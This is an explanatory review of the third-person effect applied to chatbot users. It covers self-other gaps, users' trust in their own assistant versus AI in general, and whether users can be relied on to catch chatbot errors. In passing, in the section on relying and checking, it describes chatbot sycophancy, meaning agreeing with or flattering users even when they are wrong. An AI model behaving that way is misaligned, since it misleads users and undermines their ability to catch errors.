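# The third-person effect in chatbot use and what it means for relying on users to catch errors

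## The third-person effect and the question it raises about chatbots

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves, and to act on that belief. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983, writing about newspapers, election campaigns and wartime propaganda. Communication researchers have since found the same pattern for advertising, pornography, video games and many other kinds of content, and some have begun to look for it in how people interact with AI.

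This finding matters in practice for chatbots because their mistakes reach one user at a time, in private conversations where often nobody else can notice them. If a user distrusts AI as a whole, or what it does to other people, but not the assistant they consult every day, that distrust may not make them read the assistant's answers more carefully. Whether people who distrust AI but trust their own chatbot can be relied on to catch its errors depends on what they believe about themselves and the product, and on whether those beliefs change how they read.

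### Davison's hypothesis

Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, proposed that most people who see a persuasive message in the mass media expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation can lead to action. In one of the incidents behind the idea, during the Second World War, the Japanese prepared leaflets for a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima, telling the soldiers that the war was not theirs and urging them to desert. İz (2008) recounts in *Behavioral Consequences of the Third-Person Effect on Turkish Voters* that there was no evidence the leaflets had swayed the soldiers, yet the army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison explained that the leaflets had influenced the officers, who feared that their men would desert.

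To test the idea, Davison ran a few informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, too few to prove much by themselves. In one, he asked New Yorkers how much a theme from a campaign for governor had influenced their own vote and other New Yorkers' votes. On average, they rated the influence on others higher. Davison also cited two opinion polls from 1945, in a passage that Monck reproduces in *The Third Person Effect*, a blog post about the paper. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude towards Jews in the United States. In one of the polls, over half said they expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison asked whether the respondents might be underestimating the effect on themselves, without concluding that they were wrong about other people. Forty years of research have not fully settled the question.

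Researchers now divide his hypothesis into two components. The perceptual component, usually called third-person perception, is the belief that a message influences others more than oneself. The behavioural component is what people do because of that belief. The standard example is support for censorship, since someone who feels immune to pornography may still want to ban it for the sake of others. "Third-person effect" properly covers both components, though many researchers use it for the perception alone. In the reverse pattern, called the first-person effect, people say that a message influences them more than it influences others. Researchers expect this when people are glad to admit the influence, as with an advertisement against drunk driving.

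### How large the gap is

The standard measure is a subtraction. A researcher asks how much some message influences the respondent, asks the same question about other people on the same scale, and takes the one answer from the other. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, gives it in this form:

third-person perception = perceived effect on others − perceived effect on self

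A positive result is a third-person perception and a negative one a first-person perception. Researchers can do the same subtraction with ratings of risk or skill, and "self-other gap" is a convenient name for the result in all these cases. (On skill the sign turns round, since people who think well of themselves rate others lower.)

The size of the gap depends somewhat on the order of the questions. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, showed 131 American students twelve public health announcements and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how effective each was for them and for their friends. The students rated the announcements more effective for themselves, by 0.50 points when the question about themselves came first and by 0.23 points when the question about friends did. Earlier studies disagree about whether question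 order matters, but a modest difference between two surveys that ask in different orders means little.

The third-person perception holds up well across many studies. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) pooled 32 published and unpublished studies and, as İz reports, found an overall effect of r = .50, where 0 would mean no difference between the two ratings. The gap was larger in student samples than in others, possibly because students think they are smarter than other people. In *Understanding the third-person perception* (2008), Sun, Pan and Shen analyzed 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found that the result held across different research procedures.

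The result does depend on whether people think it is good to be influenced. The later meta-analyses express the gap as d, the difference between the two average ratings in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Sun and colleagues found a large gap for undesirable messages and, for desirable ones, a slight first-person effect that they could not distinguish from zero. A 2017 meta-analysis of public service announcements by Martin Eisend likewise found almost no gap. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect*, suspected that the questions had been ambiguous. A listener who agrees with a rap song against violence but dislikes rap may report that the song had little impact, and that answer doesn't show whether the listener is open to the message. They therefore went back to both data sets and kept only advertising, whose one main purpose is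 persuasion.

| Messages | Original meta-analysis (d) | Reanalysis by Moser and colleagues (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 0.86, all media | 0.83, advertising only, 27 effect sizes |
| Ambiguous | 0.65, all media | 0.53, advertising only, 5 effect sizes |
| Desirable | −0.17, all media, interval includes zero | −0.47, advertising only, 7 effect sizes |
| Public service announcements | −0.09 | −0.16, 33 effect sizes |

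The estimate for undesirable messages barely changes. The first-person effect calls for more caution, because the larger estimate rests on seven effect sizes and the smaller one appeared only after the reviewers dropped studies they judged unsuitable. They doubted one study partly because respondents could not admit to an effect without also admitting that they had behaved badly before. That reason is sensible, but another team might have excluded different studies. In a follow-up under the same main title, Moser, Soucek and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with mock advertisements and found the first-person effect for reflection but not for behaviour. People thought that a socially desirable advertisement made them reflect more than it made others reflect, but they expected it to affect others' behaviour more than their own.

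Chatbots are hard to place in this scheme. People go to them for help, and taking good advice isn't embarrassing, but being fooled by a false answer is. When asked how much a chatbot influences them, one respondent may think of a recipe it improved and another of a court case it made up. The theory predicts that the first will report being influenced more than other people and the second less. When the content is clearly undesirable, the usual third-person pattern reappears. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026) reports third-person perception for AI-written health misinformation, and the effect was stronger among people with higher AI literacy.

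### From perception to action

The evidence for the behavioural component is much weaker. *Another Point of View* (2023) collects researchers' short responses to a review by Perloff and Shen, *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023). Two of them, Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun, point out that the meta-analytic correlation between the gap and behaviour is only .11 to .15, which corresponds to about one to two per cent of the variation in behaviour. They are even more troubled by the lack of evidence that the gap causes the behaviour. Interest in politics, for example, might make a person more likely both to see others as gullible and to act.

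Individual studies often find no link. İz gave 285 Turkish university students a report claiming that only two parties could pass the threshold for entering parliament. As expected, the students thought the report would influence others more than themselves, but this perception did not predict any change in how they intended to vote.

Part of the difficulty comes from subtracting one rating from the other. Imagine that one user rates a chatbot's influence at 1 on herself and 3 on others, on a seven-point scale, while another user answers 5 and 7. Both have a gap of 2, but the first thinks the chatbot has little influence on anyone and the second thinks it strongly influences everyone, himself included. We have no reason to expect them to behave alike. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017) raise this objection in *Thinking About the Media*, a review of the whole literature, and add that one cannot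 tell from the gap which rating is producing it.

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Write O for the perceived effect on others, S for the perceived effect on self, and Y for the behaviour, say support for a ban. A researcher who uses the gap as the predictor fits

Y = a + b(O − S)

and so forces the two ratings to have weights of equal size and opposite sign. Entering them separately gives

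Y = a + b₁O + b₂S

and leaves each weight free. If the contrast between self and others really drives support for a ban, b₁ should come out positive and b₂ negative. If people want the ban simply because they think the content harms others, b₂ should be near zero. The gap would correlate with Y even then, because O is half of it.

Some researchers tried to save the gap by adding the sum of the two ratings as a second predictor, an arrangement they call the diamond model. It does not solve the problem. Suppose that Y depends on the effect on others alone, so that Y = 0.4 × O. Since O is half the sum plus half the gap, one can rewrite this as

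Y = 0.2 × (O + S) + 0.2 × (O − S)

and now the gap has a positive weight although the self-rating plays no part whatever. The editor who introduces *Another Point of View* had once recommended the diamond model and now warns that a significant gap may reflect only one of its two ingredients. *Do difference scores make a difference on the third-person effect?* (2017) rejects both methods and recommends polynomial regression, which normally adds the squares of the two ratings and their product.

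When researchers do enter the ratings separately, the gap looks less important. Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, drew on 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants and found that the perceived effect on others predicted attitudes to censorship better than the gap did. Zhang similarly found, in a survey of 727 American adults about sexual, violent and alcohol-related content, that the more harm people thought the content did to others, the more they favoured censoring it. Respondents also thought that others would take more offence than they did, but support for censorship was associated with their own offence.

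Most studies of the behavioural component examine what people would do to protect others, but checking a chatbot's answer protects the person who checks. Checking may well depend only on the self-rating, in which case a user who gives 5 for themselves and 7 for others would check more than one who gives 1 and 3. A study that correlated checking with the gap between the ratings would miss this, because the gap is 2 for both users.

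### Why people set themselves apart

Researchers do not agree on what causes third-person perception. The explanation they offer most often is self-enhancement, meaning that people like to think they are harder to fool than others. The strongest evidence for this is that the gap between the influence people see on others and on themselves generally shrinks or reverses when the influence is something to be proud of, as one would expect if people want to look good. But some findings do not fit neatly. McLeod and colleagues cite hospital workers who thought that posters encouraging handwashing affected others more than themselves, though this could be because people feel they wash their hands already. They also cite an experiment in which the perception persisted even after researchers told participants about its self-serving roots. This is only weak evidence against self-enhancement, because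 knowing about a motive does not remove it.

Social distance may also help explain the gap. The gap tends to widen as the "others" become less like the respondent, so people expect more effect on the general public than on their friends, and parents expect more on other people's children than on their own. The evidence includes experiments as well as correlations. The gap shrank when researchers asked people to name ways they resembled the average person, and grew when researchers asked for differences. This is consistent with self-enhancement if people extend their flattering view of themselves to those close to them.

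A more mundane possibility is that people judge who is most affected by guessing who sees the most of the content. In a 1999 study of rap and death metal lyrics by Eveland and colleagues, respondents rated the groups they thought listened most as the most affected, and this assumed exposure explained the ratings better than social distance did. *Rethinking the Target Corollary* (Meirick, 2005) tested both explanations. As social distance predicts, people expected cigarette advertisements to affect the public more than their friends. Assumed exposure also mattered for the cigarette advertisements, but not for desirable messages.

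The last explanation is that "others" is vague. People find it easy to imagine a faceless audience absorbing whatever it sees, and hard to imagine doing so themselves. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001), in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people assume more exposure means more effect on others, but think the effect on themselves depends on other conditions. Making the audience less faceless seems to help. In *Another Point of View*, Myojung Chung describes studies in which readers' comments under a news article narrowed the gap, presumably because readers could see that other people argue back.

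These accounts differ in some of their predictions. The first-person effect supports self-enhancement, because assumed exposure alone would produce the same gap for desirable and undesirable messages. A 2005 study by Reid and Hogg found that social distance made a difference only for groups who seemed likely to use the medium in question. This suggests that distance alone is not enough either, since it would lead people to expect strong effects even on distant groups who never see the content. A meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues found that the size of the gap varied with the desirability of the message and with the others' vulnerability, similarity to the respondent and likelihood of being in the audience. Most likely, several processes operate at once, and their relative importance varies with the content.

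Frequent chatbot users could help to distinguish between assumed exposure and self-enhancement as explanations. People who talk to a chatbot for hours a day know that the average person does not, so they should report more influence on themselves than on the public if assumed exposure explains the effect, and less if self-enhancement does. The nearest evidence comes from video games, where heavy players admitted to effects on themselves while playing down the harm to the public. Chatbot users may also have a vaguer picture of other people than news readers do, because private conversations have no public comments and users rarely see how anyone else responds to an answer.

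### Which rating is wrong

The gap does not prove that people underestimate media influence on themselves. Suppose a hundred people use the same chatbot and rate its influence on a ten-point scale, which they all use in the same way. Each rates the influence at 3 on themselves and at 6 on the other ninety-nine. Let m be the true average influence across the hundred. Then on average people understate the influence on themselves by m − 3 and overstate the influence on others by 6 − m. These two errors add up to 3 whatever m is, so at least one of the average ratings must be wrong, but the gap does not show which.

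But the gap doesn't show which judgment is wrong. If m is 3, people judge themselves correctly and others wrongly. If m is 6, they judge others correctly and themselves wrongly, and if m is 8, they understate the influence on everyone. The gap also doesn't show that any particular person is wrong. If ten of the hundred had a true influence of 3 and the other ninety a little over 6, the average would be 6, and those ten would be right about both themselves and the others.

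In real surveys people do not all answer alike, which leaves still more room for those who say they are less influenced than others to be right. Tiedge, Silverblatt and colleagues (1991), in *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, surveyed two midwestern American cities and found that almost 90 per cent of respondents judged themselves less influenced than others. They may well be mistaken, but it is possible for all of them to be right. If the true influence is 2 for ninety people and 9 for another ten, the average is 2.7 and the ninety are all below it. This is a real possibility with chatbots, which might seriously influence only a small number of users.

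Finding out which rating is wrong requires measuring actual influence as well as perceived influence, and studies that have done so disagree. According to McLeod and colleagues, several found that people overestimate the effect on others, one attributed the gap to people underestimating the effect on themselves, one found both errors, and one found that people overestimate the effect on both themselves and others. In *Another Point of View*, Patrick Meirick describes a more recent study, from 2018, in which S. Chung and colleagues combined an experiment on opinion polls with a panel survey to compare how far people's views had moved with how far people thought they had moved. Those who had moved towards the poll result thought that others had moved more than they had, when in fact others had moved less, and those who had moved away from it made the corresponding mistake. This is better evidence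 than the gap between the ratings alone. It probably overstates the error, though, because people's answers also drift randomly between survey rounds, and sorting people by the direction in which they moved picks out that drift along with the influence.

### Believing, relying and checking

This section has so far covered what people believe about influence. Whether they catch a chatbot's errors depends on what they do with its answers, and researchers who study that use other terms. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Examples include a driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign and a writer who assumes a sentence is correct because the spelling checker has not underlined anything. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency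 to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong, makes overreliance more likely because users can easily mistake agreement for confirmation.

Calibration is how closely a user's estimate of a system's reliability matches its actual reliability. A user who expects 95 right answers out of 100 from a chatbot that gives 80 is badly calibrated. Overreliance is possible even with good calibration. Someone who knows that one answer in twenty is wrong, but not which one, will accept some wrong answers unless they check every answer. User oversight means relying on the people who use a chatbot to notice, correct and report its errors.

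### Two different gaps

Users show a self-other gap when they think the same chatbot influences, endangers or fools other people more than it does them. This is easy to confuse with the own-assistant gap, because both leave users feeling safe. The own-assistant gap is the difference between how reliable users think their own chatbot is and how reliable they think AI in general is.

A user can have either gap without the other. A teacher who thinks that her chatbot makes as many mistakes as any other, but that she spots them while her pupils do not, has only a self-other gap. Her neighbour may think that AI is mostly unreliable but that he happens to have picked a good one. If he does not also think he is harder to fool than other people, he has only an own-assistant gap. A survey that establishes one gap does not establish the other, and the forty years of research on third-person perception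 are almost entirely about people.

It is also impossible for a group of people to be less influenced, on average, than itself, but everyone in the group can have a better-than-average chatbot if most of them use one of a few leading products and "AI in general" includes every customer-service bot and poor imitation. An own-assistant gap may therefore be accurate. To show that it is a mistake, one needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and what respondents had in mind when they rated AI in general. McLeod and colleagues make the same complaint about surveys on "the media", a phrase that lumps newspapers, films and websites together, so that people tend to answer with a stereotype.

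The two beliefs could also lead people to behave differently. The teacher expects errors and trusts herself to see them, so she may read every answer and still miss errors that are beyond her ability to recognise. Her neighbour does not expect errors from his assistant, so he may not check for them.

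## How users compare themselves with other users

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed a national sample of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. On average, respondents thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people could. They also expected to gain more from it than others would, which is a first-person effect.

The gap respondents saw between their own skill and other users' depended on how much they felt they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. If people judged their skill by real evidence, one would expect actual knowledge to matter. This gives some reason to doubt the self-ratings, but it isn't decisive, because knowing facts about ChatGPT is different from being able to catch its mistakes. A pharmacist who doesn't know how a language model works may still spot a wrong dose.

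### Why benefits and risks give opposite answers

曾, 李 and 吳 (2025), in *Exploring the Antecedents of Risk Perception toward Generative AI*, analysed the answers of 974 Generation X, millennial and Generation Z respondents to the 2024 Taiwan Internet Survey. All three generations gave the more familiar third-person answer, that the risks of AI affected others more than themselves. ChatGPT use did not predict the size of this gap in any generation. AI literacy predicted it only in Generation X, where people with higher AI literacy had a smaller gap.

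If assumed exposure explained third-person perception, heavier users of ChatGPT should perceive a smaller gap between the effects on themselves and on others, but the Taiwanese data don't show this. The data are not a strong test, however, because many risks of AI, such as fraud or job loss, can affect people who never use a chatbot.

The American and Taiwanese results look contradictory, but in both cases people gave the answer that was better for them, with more of the benefit or less of the harm. That is what self-enhancement predicts. A single belief about skill would also produce both answers, without any further flattery. Suppose that a chatbot's benefit to a user is B = 10s and its harm is H = 10(1 − s), where s is the user's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. A respondent who puts her own skill at 0.7 and other people's at 0.5 will then expect:

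| | Herself | Others | Others − self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Harm | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Benefit and harm together | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A user may think that she benefits more from a chatbot than others do (a first-person effect) and that its risks affect others more (a third-person perception). If a researcher asks her only how much the chatbot "influences" people, she may report no difference between herself and others. Real responses are less clear-cut, but this example shows why the question of whether chatbot users think others are more affected is unlikely to have a single answer.

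In two surveys reported in *Social robots are good for me, but better for other people*, Liu and Hancock found that people thought social robots would benefit others more than themselves. Perhaps they pictured someone lonelier or frailer who needed a robot more. If so, the first-person effect for ChatGPT, in which people think they benefit more than others do, may depend on seeing it as a tool for capable people. The effect might weaken or reverse for a chatbot sold as a companion.

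### Who did the work, and who uses the tools

People also judge themselves differently from others when they estimate how much of a piece of work came from a chatbot. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants. Half the participants made something with ChatGPT, or imagined doing so, while the other half thought about someone else making the same thing. The tasks included job applications, student assignments and brainstorming. Everyone estimated what percentage of the result came from ChatGPT.

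According to RSM (2024), the Rotterdam business school where the three researchers work, people credited themselves with about 54 per cent of their own output but credited another person with about 38 per cent of theirs. They thought they used ChatGPT mostly for inspiration and that others used it to hand over the task. They also found their own use more acceptable than other people's.

Each participant judged only one person, so the 16-point difference cannot come from a wish to look good in a side-by-side comparison. It could come partly from writers remembering the suggestions they rejected and the sentences they rewrote, which other people don't see. Even if the belief is innocent, it could affect whether users catch errors. Someone who thinks ChatGPT only gave her ideas will assume that the judgement in the text is her own, and may see less reason to check it. This is a guess, since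 the studies are about credit and acceptability, not error checking.

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked about tools that rewrite a message, change how a voice sounds or alter a face on video. In their first study, 477 British adults looked at six examples and rated how likely they and others were to use each, on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.80 for themselves and 3.73 for others. In the second, 765 Americans rated three examples from 0 to 100, and each person judged either their own use or other people's, but not both. The gap was still there:

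| Second study, 0 to 100 | Own use | Others' use |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | 40 | 71 |
| How acceptable | 53 | 58 |

People thus rated their own use lower for likelihood than for acceptability, and did the opposite for other people's use. The two ratings were also more strongly related when people judged themselves. A 10-point increase in acceptability was associated with a 7.8-point increase in expected use for oneself, but only a 3.4-point increase for others. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use the tools irresponsibly, but "irresponsibly" seems too strong. People know their own intentions but have to guess at those of strangers, so their predictions about strangers would probably follow their own standards less closely.

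The two sets of studies also had different results on acceptability. Participants in the Rotterdam studies were more lenient towards themselves, whereas the Americans in Purcell's studies were slightly more lenient towards others. The tools may explain the difference, because altering one's face on a video call is harder to describe as inspiration. Timing may also play a part. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, points out that Purcell and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use, and that they left "others" undefined.

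More recent evidence suggests that people underestimate how many others use these tools. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) guessed on average that 42.4 per cent of the US population used chatbots to write or edit messages, which was too low. They thought that their friends, relatives and close colleagues used them even less than the general population did. Purcell and colleagues had found that people rated others' use above their own, and inferred that people overestimate others' use. But people who expected in 2022 to use AI very little may instead have been wrong about their own future use.

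Academics worry about their colleagues in ways that sound much like a self-other gap. For *LLMs as Research Tools*, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 published researchers, 81 per cent of whom had used language models in their work. In written comments, many feared that relying on the models would damage the skills and diligence of future researchers. One feared that researchers would get lazy and eventually have the models write whole papers.

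The survey does not establish that these researchers trust their own use and distrust everyone else's. Its rating questions covered how often respondents used the models, how beneficial, risky and acceptable they thought this was, and how comfortable they were disclosing it, but not how their own care compared with their colleagues'. Some respondents clearly applied the warning to themselves, including one who wrote, "You have to check everything it tells you". The sample is also unusual, because Liao and colleagues emailed more than 107,000 authors and only about 1.6 per cent clicked through to the survey.

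Not everyone who talks about AI dwells on other people's weaknesses. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* describes three American focus groups on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Only one group talked mainly about how badly other people understood and coped with the technology. Another was more interested in what its own members could do with AI, and the third in the people who might misuse it.

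### Whether confident people do better

None of this shows whether people who think they are hard to fool actually are. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this for social bots, which are software-controlled social media accounts that look like real people's. In two experiments, participants looked at twenty profiles and tried to tell the bots from the humans, without learning whether they were right. Before and after the task, they rated how much bots influenced them and others, and how good they were at recognising bots.

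Before the task, participants rated the influence of bots at 2.0 on themselves and 3.1 on others, on a five-point scale. This gap of about 1.2 standard deviations is well above the average for undesirable messages in the meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues. After the task, the ratings rose to 2.3 and 3.5, so the gap widened slightly. Yan and colleagues had no control group, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

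Participants were fairly confident at the start, averaging 4.8 out of 7, but their confidence barely predicted their accuracy. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 1.1 percentage points more accuracy, so a person at the top of the scale would correctly classify only about one more profile out of twenty than a person at the bottom. Confidence explained less than one per cent of the variation in accuracy.

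After the task, average confidence fell to 4.2 and was no longer reliably related to accuracy. Participants whose confidence rose did slightly worse than the rest. Yan and colleagues connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that people with little skill are especially bad at judging how little they have. The evidence for this connection is weak, since each one-point increase in confidence was associated with a drop in accuracy of less than a fifth of a profile.

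Someone who is bad at recognising fake accounts could still be good at finding false statements in a chatbot's answer. But the result fits Chung and colleagues' finding about knowledge. In both studies, people's sense of their own ability was little related to the closest objective measure of it.

### Whether hard tasks make people modest

A study of false health messages comes closer to chatbot errors. For *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect*, Chen and Chiu recruited 497 adult users of LINE, the dominant messaging app in Taiwan. Participants read false health information that was either written by GPT-4 or adapted by the researchers from real rumours written by people. The GPT-4 versions contained details that make an invented answer convincing, such as exact percentages and citations to nonexistent research.

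People who rated themselves higher on AI literacy, critical thinking and the ability to verify information had larger self-other gaps. The standardised coefficients were .22, .18 and .24, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in each trait went with a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the gap. These were self-ratings, and the participants' performance gives little reason to take them at face value. When they had to say whether messages came from AI or from a person, they were right 53.2 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. (Knowing who wrote a message is not the same as knowing that it is false, so some of them may have been better at resisting the claims than at naming the source.)

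Chen and Chiu also asked how much mental effort it took to judge the message, which they call cognitive load. The more effort people reported, the smaller their gap (coefficient −.30). They argue that this is because people who find the judgement easy think "I can tell, but others can't", while knowledgeable people who struggle realise that everyone is vulnerable. If this is right, people should feel less superior to other users as AI-written falsehoods become harder to detect.

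The argument is plausible, but the coefficient does not show it. Write G for the gap, A for self-rated ability and L for cognitive load. The claim is about the last term in

G = a + b₁A + b₂L + b₃(A × L)

If difficulty weakens the effect of ability, b₃ should be negative. Chen and Chiu report that higher load goes with a smaller gap, so b₂ is negative, but they give no estimate of b₃. If b₃ were zero, a difficult message would reduce everyone's gap by the same amount, and the gaps of more and less able people would differ by as much as before. Chen and Chiu also relied on participants' own reports of effort instead of making the task harder for some of them, and a person who says that a message was hard to judge may simply be more willing to admit weakness.

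Another of their results fits the argument poorly. Participants who said the message confused them had slightly larger gaps, not smaller ones. Chen and Chiu suggest that confused people protect their self-image by assuming that others would also be confused but would believe the message anyway. That could be true, but it would mean that difficulty can either widen or narrow the gap, and one would need to know in advance which to expect.

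Their second experiment supports the idea better. They randomly assigned 378 people either to read about travel or to take a short lesson on how AI works, fact-checking or emotional manipulation. Each lesson included about seven minutes of practice. All three lessons narrowed the gap compared with the travel text, by 0.38 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The lesson on manipulation, which taught people to recognise tactics such as false urgency, also improved their ability to identify AI-written messages more than the other two did.

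People who already considered themselves literate saw a larger difference between themselves and others, while people who had just received some training saw a smaller one. Practising on real examples may have shown participants how easily they could be wrong, which is close to Chen and Chiu's idea. That effect would also help explain why more literate members of Generation X had smaller gaps in the Taiwan Internet Survey, although one result in one age group could easily be due to chance.

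### What the gaps predict about policy

According to Davison's hypothesis, people who think others are vulnerable should want to protect them. For AI, this is only partly true, depending on which gap researchers measure and which policy they ask about.

| Study | Self-other gap | Support for regulation | Support for literacy programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Skill with ChatGPT | Lower | Higher |
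| Chung and colleagues | Benefit from ChatGPT | — | Higher |
| 曾 and colleagues | Risk from AI | No significant link | — |
| Yan and colleagues | Influence of social bots | No significant link | — |
| Chen and Chiu | Influence of false health messages | Higher, for mandatory AI labels | Higher |

The usual link between the gap and behaviour is so weak that researchers can miss it in a small sample, which may explain the Taiwanese null result. If the survey's three generations were about equal in size, each had some 325 people. With groups that size, researchers would miss a true correlation of .11 in any one generation about half the time, and in all three about one time in eight. They would miss a true correlation of .15 in all three about one time in eighty. The survey therefore makes a sizeable link unlikely, but is compatible with one at the bottom of the range that earlier meta-analyses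 found.

In the social-bot experiments, the share of participants who favoured the strictest measures rose from 27.1 per cent before the task to 38.6 per cent after it. Yan and colleagues tested whether these changes could be explained by changes in the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself, and then tested the two components separately. The change in the gap was not a significant predictor. The change in perceived influence on others was significant, while the change in perceived influence on oneself had a coefficient of zero. This agrees with the earlier research on censorship, in which perceived influence on others was the main predictor. But all the predictors together explained only about three per cent of the variation, so most of the change in participants' views on regulation remains unexplained.

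Feeling competent predicts views on regulation more consistently. In the American survey, people who placed their own skill further above other people's were less supportive of regulating ChatGPT. In the bot experiments, people who lost confidence in their ability to spot bots moved towards supporting stricter rules. In Taiwan, millennials and members of Generation X who used ChatGPT more were less favourable to regulation, as were members of Generation Z with higher AI literacy. The studies used different measures in different populations, and none shows that actual or perceived competence causes these views. People who like a technology may both use it more and want fewer rules for it. Chung's result also depends on the difference between people's ratings of themselves and of others, so it could be due entirely to how they rated themselves.

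In Chung's data, people who thought that others use ChatGPT badly wanted less regulation and more education. If this pattern is real, it is nearly the reverse of the standard third-person effect, since their low opinion of others' use gives them a reason to want regulation. These people may prefer education because regulation would also restrict their own use, whereas a literacy programme would change only the people they think need it.

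However, support for literacy programmes may be weak. Chen and Chiu found that people with larger gaps were more in favour of media literacy education but less confident that it would work. When Yan and colleagues had participants rank countermeasures against bots, only 7.1 per cent put media literacy campaigns first, compared with 25.8 per cent for legislation aimed at the platforms and 22.8 per cent for penalties for bot operators. It is easy to approve of education when respondents don't have to weigh it against other measures. People who support it because they think others lack skill also have little reason to enrol themselves.

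### Whether the gaps predict checking

None of these studies of AI measured whether people with a larger self-other gap check a chatbot's answers more or less often. They measured opinions, estimates and intentions. Yan and colleagues also compared confidence with performance, but only in recognizing fake accounts. Outside research on AI, *Does a perceptual gap lead to actions against digital misinformation?* examines how medical students in China act in response to misinformation, but public misinformation is a different problem from an error in a private answer.

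A user who thinks she is more skilled than others may check a chatbot's answers more often, because she expects to be able to find mistakes, or less often, because she expects mistakes to be obvious. To find out which, researchers would have to plant errors in the answers, record whether users opened a source or asked a follow-up question, and relate this to users' ratings of themselves and of others, treating the two ratings as separate variables.

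The nearest existing evidence comes from Chen and Chiu, who asked participants what they would do with a false health message. Participants with larger gaps were less willing to forward it unchanged, which is a sensible precaution if they doubted it, but more willing to forward it with a note such as "please verify independently". The note may protect recipients, but it leaves the checking to them.

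## How users compare their own assistant with AI in general

Users who don't rate their own skill highly may still see little need to check a chatbot's answers if they think their chatbot is one of the more reliable ones. Researchers could measure directly how common this belief is by asking people how often their own assistant is wrong and how often AI chatbots in general are wrong. No published study appears to have asked the same people both questions, so nobody knows whether the two estimates differ, or by how much.

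Some studies measure part of this comparison. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 Americans in May 2025 how often generative AI tools make mistakes. Seventy per cent said at least sometimes, 18 per cent said rarely and 2 per cent said never, but the researchers did not ask how often people's own tools did. *Digital Companionship* (2025) covers both people's own chatbot and AI in general, but with different questions. Users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, said whether they would take their chatbot's advice about school and work, and whether interacting with AI was risky, so subtracting one answer from the other would not give a difference in reliability.

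Research on medical AI has a similar gap. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of 41 papers on public opinion, distinguishes trust in AI generally from trust in a particular tool, and reports that research has not explored why people trust AI in one application but not another.

### A survey that could find the gap

Respondents to such a survey would first name the assistant they use most. They would then imagine 100 questions like the ones they usually ask it, and estimate how many that assistant would get wrong and how many a typical AI chatbot would get wrong. Half the respondents would make the two estimates in the opposite order. Both estimates should cover the same questions, because otherwise a programmer might rate her assistant on code and AI in general on the fake videos she sees online.

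To find out whether any gap is accurate, researchers would also have to put a sample of the respondents' questions to the assistants and mark the answers. Write p for the accuracy people perceive and a for the accuracy the test finds. The part of the gap that the facts do not justify is

excess = (p_own − p_general) − (a_own − a_general)

which is the same as

excess = (p_own − a_own) − (p_general − a_general)

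Suppose a user thinks his assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and AI chatbots in general 70 per cent, while the true figures are 90 and 85. He thinks the gap is 25 points when it is 5, so he overestimates it by 20. Only 5 of those 20 points come from overrating his own assistant, and the other 15 come from underrating chatbots in general. Underrating them may be unfair to other products, but it doesn't lead him to trust a wrong answer from his own assistant.

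A simpler experiment could look for favouritism without measuring anybody's true accuracy. Researchers would show all participants the same answers, some with planted errors. They would tell a random half that the answers came from the assistant they use, and the other half that the answers came from a different chatbot. If the first half rated the answers as more accurate, the difference would be due to the name alone.

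### What a conversation changes

In the closest experiment to date, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) compared people who had just talked briefly to a chatbot with people who had not (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). They ran the experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of such systems. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, a model much weaker than today's.

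After talking with the chatbot, people feared it less and enjoyed it more. They also became somewhat less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine. Their views of AI in more abstract or speculative areas changed little, and their hopes for what AI might do for society did not change. An own-assistant gap could begin this way, with people warming to the one system they have used while their opinion of AI as a whole stays the same.

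However, the same conversation made participants more critical and realistic about what the chatbot could do. People can enjoy talking to a chatbot they know is unreliable. If experience generally has these effects, regular users might like their own assistant more than AI in general without thinking it more accurate.

A smaller study does compare ratings by the same people on nearly the same scale. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) asked 60 people to rate their trust in automated agents in general. They then had three conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare, and leading a difficult team, and afterwards rated their trust in that chatbot. The average rating was 3.57 for automated agents in general and 3.85 for the chatbot, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

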